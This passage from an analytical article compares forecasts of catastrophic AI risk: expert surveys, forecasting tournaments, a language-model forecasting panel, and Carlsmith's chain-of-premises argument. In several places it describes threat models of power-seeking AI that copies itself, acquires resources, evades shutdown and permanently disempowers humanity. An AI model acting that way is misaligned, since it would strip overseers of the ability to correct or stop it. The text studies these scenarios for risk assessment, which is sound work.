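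The study also asked all the experts to choose their top three concerns from the full list of risks, including those outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth for severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that experts may be swayed by whatever is prominent outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale leaves out. Three rounds of feedback did not produce a shared list of priorities.

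### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then debated them in online teams and could revise their forecasts.

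Forecasting tournaments normally pay for accuracy, but organisers can't score forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It also included dozens of shorter-range questions so that researchers can later check whether people who forecast accurately for 2024 and 2030 also do so for 2050.

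The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%. The groups differed most on AI. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at about 3%. IDM gives "near 3 per cent" as the tournament's result, which omits the superforecasters' lower estimate.

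The study was designed in the hope that months of paid argument would bring the groups together, but it didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Several participants later partly blamed the format. One doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. Another recalled having a dozen teammates, most known only by anonymous usernames, and said that a single early forecast about pandemics took 90 minutes.

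The expert group was unusual too. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. One reader of the announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months to debate such threats may not think like their colleagues who never signed up.

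### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Returning to the same people makes it easier to identify changes of opinion than comparing one-off surveys, where the respondents may also have changed.

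The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of AI's impact on society by 2040, made in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. Panellists used a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages compare the same people, the modest rise reflects a change in their views rather than a different mix of respondents.

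Medians can hide a wide spread of opinion within such a panel. In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at about 30% or less.

The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. These forecasts are conditional on slow or rapid AI progress. In the slow-progress world, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress world, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and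 physical tasks.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes a world with rapid AI progress by 2030 as roughly five times as dangerous. That is true of its estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The comparison doesn't show that speed causes the whole difference, because such a world might also have fiercer competition between countries, which could raise the risk by itself. The institute claims only that the comparison partly isolates the added danger.

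Experts also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow world.

In the same wave, estimates depended heavily on the threshold for disaster. Panellists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, compared with 2% for another definition of AI disaster by the same year. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than experts on this question, although they had given much lower probabilities of extinction than experts in the XPT.

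One question dealt with slower political harm. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, which include the US, India and Germany, will also have become authoritarian, bringing the total to four or more. The median expert put the chance of five or more at 5%. The panel used an existing index because there is no agreed measure of this type of harm, so its forecasts depend on how that index defines an authoritarian state. A country whose citizens lost much of their influence would not count if the index still classed it as non-authoritarian.

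The rules for settling a question can matter as much as its subject. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey wave closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models.

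### A vote share mistaken for a probability

To combine conditional forecasts into one overall figure, a modeller needs to know how likely each world is. Suppose only the slow and rapid worlds were possible. With a 20% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. With a 60% chance, it would be 6.8%.

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for the state of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but this figure is a predicted share of the panel, not a probability that panellists gave.

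The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to overrate it and choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses "rapid", and expect no one to choose it otherwise. Both could sensibly answer 23%, although the first expert thinks progress will not be rapid.

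Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed this out, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected result is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. A co-author of the report had defended the original wording. No official statistic can settle questions like this, so a vote of informed people is a reasonable way to settle them. That is a good reason to ask experts to predict the vote, but the share they predict is not the probability of the scenario.

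Critics also complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. The institute replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so anyone who expected less could still pick "slow". A year later, the programming part looks much less ambitious, given how much systems have improved on METR's test tasks, though those are tidier than freelance jobs. Readers of the 2026 figures may still take "slow progress" to mean no progress, when the experts were imagining a good deal of improvement.

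### Language models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which replaces the human panel with language models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family, and publishes the median of their forecasts. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

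On 10 September, the four models' median forecast for a global catastrophe caused by AI was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The LEAP experts had given 0.3%, 2% and 5% to a similar question. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest figure, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The other three models roughly agreed with each other, because the median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, and it can only be 6% here if both are between 4.5% and 7.5%.

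The institute can ask language models about many more outcomes and dates than a human panel would tolerate, and it can repeat the exercise whenever the news changes. It also asks the models what would happen if AI advanced faster than expected over the following six months. When it told each model to assume progress at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The argument for taking these forecasts seriously is based on the models' record on short-range questions, where the institute says the best models now match superforecasters.

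However, four models from two companies are a narrow sample, and they have probably learned from much of the same text, including earlier surveys of AI risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' extinction question. The headline answer, 10%, matches human researchers' median in 2024. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, and developers' choices in shaping their behaviour. If so, adding a language model's forecast to a survey of experts partly counts the experts twice.

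A more awkward problem is that AI systems are being used to estimate the risk from AI. The companies that sell these systems also decide how they should talk about the subject. If a system had goals its developers did not intend, which is one of the dangers at issue, its forecast of that danger would be the least trustworthy. AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the human experts', so the models' estimates are not obviously too low, but this is weak reassurance because nobody knows what an unbiased figure would be. Human experts also have interests, since many build AI or earn their living by warning about it, but a panel can include people whose interests conflict. Four models from two rival companies offer much less of that variety.

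### Why the figures do not line up

| Study | Who answered | What counts as the bad outcome | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters and experts, 169 in all | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Medians of 0.38% (superforecasters) and about 3% (AI experts) |
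| MIT and Queensland Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts, rating risks they knew about | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | Experts on a standing panel | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | Median 5% |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | The same panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
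| AIRO, September 2026 | Four language models | At least 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | Median 12.3% |

Only AIRO and the first LEAP row use nearly the same question. In comparisons between other rows, a higher percentage does not necessarily mean that the group was more worried. The AI Impacts figure could exceed LEAP's 5% simply because its question includes disempowerment without mass death and has no deadline.

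Forecasts from different surveys can sometimes be roughly converted for comparison, even when they seem to reflect completely different views of the world. The Delphi study's 10% by 2030 and LEAP's 5% by 2100 are an example. LEAP's question about smaller disasters uses the same $100 billion threshold as the Delphi study. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, which is at least roughly similar to the Delphi figures.

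The LEAP and Delphi estimates still do not measure the same thing. LEAP's 15% covers all types of AI disaster together and includes disasters with as few as 50 deaths, while the Delphi experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 separate risks, most of which had a higher threshold. The Delphi experts do seem more pessimistic, but by much less than the headline numbers imply.

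## Why do informed forecasters disagree so widely?

Differences in question wording explain only part of the spread between forecasts. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 well-informed people the same question, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and paid them to debate it for eight weeks. At the end, the median forecast was 20% in one half of the group and 0.12% in the other.

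### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain that they chose the two sides for their opposing views. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had each put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%. They found these participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

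Both sides used the same definition of existential catastrophe: humanity dies out, or for at least a million years either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. If AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive, that would probably not count.

The sceptics first read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history. The two sides then debated on a private forum. Each participant also had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which they summarised each other's views. Most of the sceptics attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

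The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the prospect of regulation and other policy responses, which governments had begun to discuss after the release of GPT-4.

People in adversarial collaborations often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Forecasters who disagree about the year 2100 can't run an experiment together and look at the result, as these scholars can.

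### Measuring what would change a forecast

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change a long-term forecast. The institute was already developing a method called conditional trees for finding them. An interviewer asks an expert which near-term event would most change their estimate of the long-term risk. The expert then estimates the risk if the event happens and if it doesn't, which creates two branches. Further questions can split the branches again.

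A question is informative if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast substantially. The institute's measure, the value of information (VOI), combines the two. If U is the long-term catastrophe and C is the near-term event,

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

P(U|C) is the forecast of U if C happens, D measures how far a forecast has moved from p to q, and the logarithms are to base 10. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will demonstrate by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a demonstration would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and its absence would lower the forecast to 15.7%. The VOI of this question is about 0.0045. The best possible question, asking an infallible oracle whether the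 catastrophe happens, would score about 0.217, so the near-term question has about 2% of the maximum VOI.

For the conditional trees study, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. They include whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, will double every two years until 2030, and whether developers will shut down a system before 2050 because it sought power. Eight superforecasters then made the conditional forecasts needed to calculate VOI. On average, the study's questions due to be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The public can forecast ten questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), on the forecasting website Metaculus.

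The ninefold improvement shows that interviews can produce better questions than choosing by popularity. But the result comes from only eight people, and the absolute gain may still be small because the baseline was very small. VOI measures how much a forecaster expects to learn, so a question can score well even if the forecaster is wrong about what its answer would imply.

### The questions that would move each side

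In the adversarial collaboration, participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows how five possible events by 2030 would change the median forecasts, which started at 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned forecast if it does | Sceptics' forecast if it does |
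|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
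| Experts agree on an alignment solution that should work in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The first question did the most to bring the two sides together, but its effect was small. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points (both names are pseudonyms). If the evaluator's answer is yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If the answer is no, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's estimates into a 22% chance of a yes, which makes the expected gap 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, about one point less than before.

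The rules of probability partly guarantee a small result. A consistent forecaster cannot expect to become less worried, because anyone who expected that should already be less worried. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Blake and Yael can expect to converge only because they disagree about how likely a yes is. A surprising yes from the evaluator would still multiply the median sceptic's forecast by ten. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents do not settle the question by themselves, because a yes requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can do all three things.

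Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their forecast if US growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if the US required testing before AI systems are released. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

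Participants may also have misjudged how they would react. With ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant said two AI incidents with large and rising death tolls would raise their forecast to 37%. With about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting forecast.

### Which cases to compare AI with

The sceptics tended to start from the low base rate of rapid change in the world. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases, called a reference class. Humanity has survived for about 3,000 centuries. If an event hasn't happened in n trials, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace puts its chance in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Treating each century as a trial gives about a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next one. Past alarms about technology, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, also make sceptics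 doubt new ones.

Concerned participants tended to start from what happened when a more capable species arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans reached them. If AI becomes far more capable than people, this reference class implies a much higher risk.

The choice affects how people respond to the same evidence. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both see evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by five:

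0.1%: odds of 1/999 become 5/999, or about 0.5%

25%: odds of 1/3 become 5/3, or about 62%

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If they both reason correctly, the first person's estimate rises to about 0.5% and the second's to about 62.5%, so the gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 62. To raise the first person's estimate to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

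A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing any evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree if each knows the other's conclusion. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of a shared prior is doubtful in practice. It is especially doubtful for AI risk, because forecasters who choose different reference classes are largely choosing different priors.

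Both reference classes have serious flaws. None of the 3,000 centuries contained a machine more capable than people, so they are weak evidence about a century that might contain one. The animal comparison ignores that people design AI and can decide how to use it. Blake also pointed out that humans have never tried to exterminate cockroaches everywhere, even though many people dislike them. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out since humans appeared.

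One response is to combine the two starting points. Someone who gives 90% weight to a starting point of 0.1% and 10% to one of 25% gets about 2.6%. To end up near 0.12%, they would have to give the second less than 0.1% weight. A sceptic can reasonably avoid this by arguing that the animal comparison implies far less than 25% for this century. But the sceptics' forecast then depends on rejecting the comparison almost completely, or on confidence that the danger will come later.

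### Agreement over a thousand years

The sceptics expected the danger to come later. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

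Participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The medians for the separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. The concerned group's forecast is less than five times the sceptics' by 2100, and the two are close over the full thousand years. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's forecast is more than 160 times the sceptics'. This suggests that much of the dispute is about timing and about how bad the outcome would be.

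The two groups agree less than they appear to, however, because their similar totals include quite different fears. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse, and much less worried that AI would wipe out humanity on its own. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also even harder to defend than those for 2100.

### Other explanations for the gap

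Selection explains much of the gap between 20% and 0.12%. The organisers chose people from opposite ends of the debate, so these figures do not represent typical experts and typical forecasters. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to work on AI safety. But selection can't explain why so few participants changed their minds after the two sides met.

Some critics' suspicion that the XPT's superforecasters simply didn't know the arguments about AI now looks weak. The sceptics studied the subject for weeks and could summarise most of the other side's case. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement. But people can summarise an argument without being able to judge it, and one sceptic admitted to being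 completely outside their expertise on the price of computing power. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed that the sceptics' account of their opponents' views left out the concerned group's first point, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

Social influence is harder to rule out. Each side found that, of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would give no weight to alignment researchers changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people they trust would change their minds only for good reasons, but the study cannot separate this from pressure to conform. Another reader argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake because, if right, they would be among the most important people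 in history.

The size of the disagreement also depends on how the outcome is defined. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The ratio between the medians was much smaller than for existential catastrophe, though the gap in percentage points was still large.

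The two sides also disagreed about how society would respond to AI. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people will have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Sceptics expected early accidents to provoke a strong reaction. Views on this can change. Three concerned participants cited policy when they lowered their forecasts, although the group had mostly not expected new policies to change its forecasts much.

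The working paper *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises behind disputes in podcast debates about AI into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Moral differences seem to explain little of the gap in the adversarial collaboration. Several sceptics said their own forecasts were worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity required the same policies as a 25% chance.

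### The best case for each side

The sceptics' best argument is that long, theoretical predictions about the future usually fail. For AI to cause human extinction by 2100, people would have to build extremely capable AI, lose control of it and fail to stop it, and the AI would have to kill even people in remote places. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, and the arguments for high risk did not persuade them. One reader of the institute's summary called this a strong sign that the arguments are not good enough.

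The superforecasters' record is mostly on political questions that resolve within two years, so it may not carry over to forecasts about AI in 2100. Another reader pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will differ, which takes several steps of theory, whereas sceptics can point to the past. This explains why the concerned group's arguments are longer, but the extra length doesn't make them more reliable.

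The concerned group's best argument is that humanity's survival also depends on a long list of conditions. Developers would have to solve a technical problem that nobody has solved, while competing with each other. Governments would have to act in time, and every sufficiently powerful system would have to stay under control. Sceptics get a low risk because they multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong, while concerned forecasters do the same for everything that must go right and get a low chance of survival. One concerned participant called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure".

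## Can a long-term risk be calculated from a chain of premises?

Forecasters who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can list everything that would have to happen before it, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. They can then see which steps they disagree about.

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which people permanently lose power to AI systems they can no longer control. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the adversarial collaboration.

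The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a system with a faulty goal could have a reason to acquire them and to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

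| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
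| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication follows a standard rule of probability. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The bar means "given that", so the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems applies only to a future in which APS systems are affordable and people badly want them. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to give such systems exactly the right goals, but he thought developers might still remove most of the dangerous behaviour, catch much of the rest in testing, and limit what the systems can do. He gave only 40% to a total loss of human power because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control.

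Carlsmith called his numbers subjective and unstable. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six original figures in the report, so readers can't tell which steps he had come to consider more likely.

### How much the answer can move

Small changes to every premise can change the result a lot. If each probability is ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product is about 13%. If each is ten points lower, it is 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise deserves 40% or 50%, yet an uncertainty of ten points in either direction on every premise changes the answer by a factor of eight. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which arguments were fresh in his mind.

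Changing the probability of one premise and leaving the others fixed can mislead. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will be affordable by 2070, and changes only that premise, would calculate an overall risk of 7.9%. But Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems partly reflected the possibility that researchers would have 50 years to work on the problem. If the systems arrive in ten years, the 40% should probably rise.

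Twelve outside reviewers gave their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Six were 2% or less. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave a 0.1% probability that safe systems would be difficult to build and a 0.5% probability that humans would lose all power. Those two figures alone reduce the product by a factor of 200,000, far more than his answers to the other four questions do.

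The highest estimate came from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a three-premise version of the argument and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his hope came from the possibility that the AI systems in the argument would take longer to arrive than he expected.

The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters how likely each premise was. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Their medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The first three multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so the superforecasters were more worried than he was that people would build such systems and find them hard to make safe. They were much less worried about the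 last three premises, which cover what would happen next. A direct forecast of catastrophe by 2070 would have shown only that the superforecasters gave 1% and Carlsmith 5%.

The 40% figure for the final premise reflects a different kind of disagreement. Whether a future without human control would be a catastrophe depends partly on what the AI systems would do with it and partly on what is worth valuing. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record carries little authority. He also didn't move his estimates for the other premises far towards the superforecasters', because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

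### Errors that grow with the number of steps

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each about a 50% chance, which implied an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that long chains tend to produce estimates that are too low.

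One upset doesn't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky objects to the reasoning behind it. He suspects that Silver judged the later stages by imagining the candidate of 2015, rather than one who had already won several months of primaries. Even people who know they should adjust for this find it hard to adjust enough.

Treating the steps in a chain as independent can cause a large error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that making AI safe is a hard problem, and that two steps towards catastrophe are each 90% likely if it is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. But if the first step happens, the problem is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. The correct chance of both is therefore 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%.

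People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. By late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a summary of Yudkowsky's argument, notes that this implies something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. A careful forecaster might have thought 90% overconfident. Over six steps, such caution greatly lowers the final estimate, since six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, but six at 70% to only 12%. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time gets 1.6% with six steps and 0.1% with ten.

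Answers to Carlsmith's questions show signs of this effect. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, gave premises that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. Neither gap is a reliable measure of the bias, because the product of the medians for each premise need not equal the median overall estimate, and Kokotajlo may have counted catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

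Carlsmith's premises don't cover every way that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity when there was little money in it. Carlsmith therefore describes his 5% as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, so it can't be compared directly with survey estimates of all existential risk from AI.

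A defender of the method can reply that a single overall guess contains the same judgements, but nobody can inspect them. Anyone who answers "10%" has taken some view on whether people will build these systems and whether they could stop them. Carlsmith adds that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer when the list of steps is right and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

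But the division into steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same argument, but lists as a separate condition that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is still in training. Adding a condition that Carlsmith's premises already assume should not change the overall probability, because the other probabilities should rise to compensate. In practice, people may not raise them enough.

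As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this proved much, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. A more informative check would be to give one group of forecasters three premises and another group six, and compare their answers.

### When safety is the chain

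Soares objects to Carlsmith's framing because, like the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, he sees survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, makes a similar point in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it could avoid one particular disaster. He worries that Carlsmith's framing pushes everyone's estimates down.

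Listing the conditions for safety, instead of those for catastrophe, reverses the bias. If safety needs five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 33%. A forecaster who says 80% out of caution when the true figure is 95% will therefore overestimate the chance of catastrophe. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the same problem in arguments that list many separate routes to an outcome. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is below 10%.

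*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, also builds an estimate from premises. It sets out four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might be harmless, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. On this view, a catastrophe requires all four protections to fail.

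Suppose each of four safeguards has an independent 50% chance of working. If any one is enough to prevent catastrophe, the risk is 6.25%. If all four are needed, as a pessimist might say of a similar list, the risk is 93.75%. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists may therefore be about whether safeguards can replace one another, rather than how well each one works. An effective ban could make the other safeguards unnecessary, but a good method for giving AI harmless goals would not be enough if some developers refused to use it.

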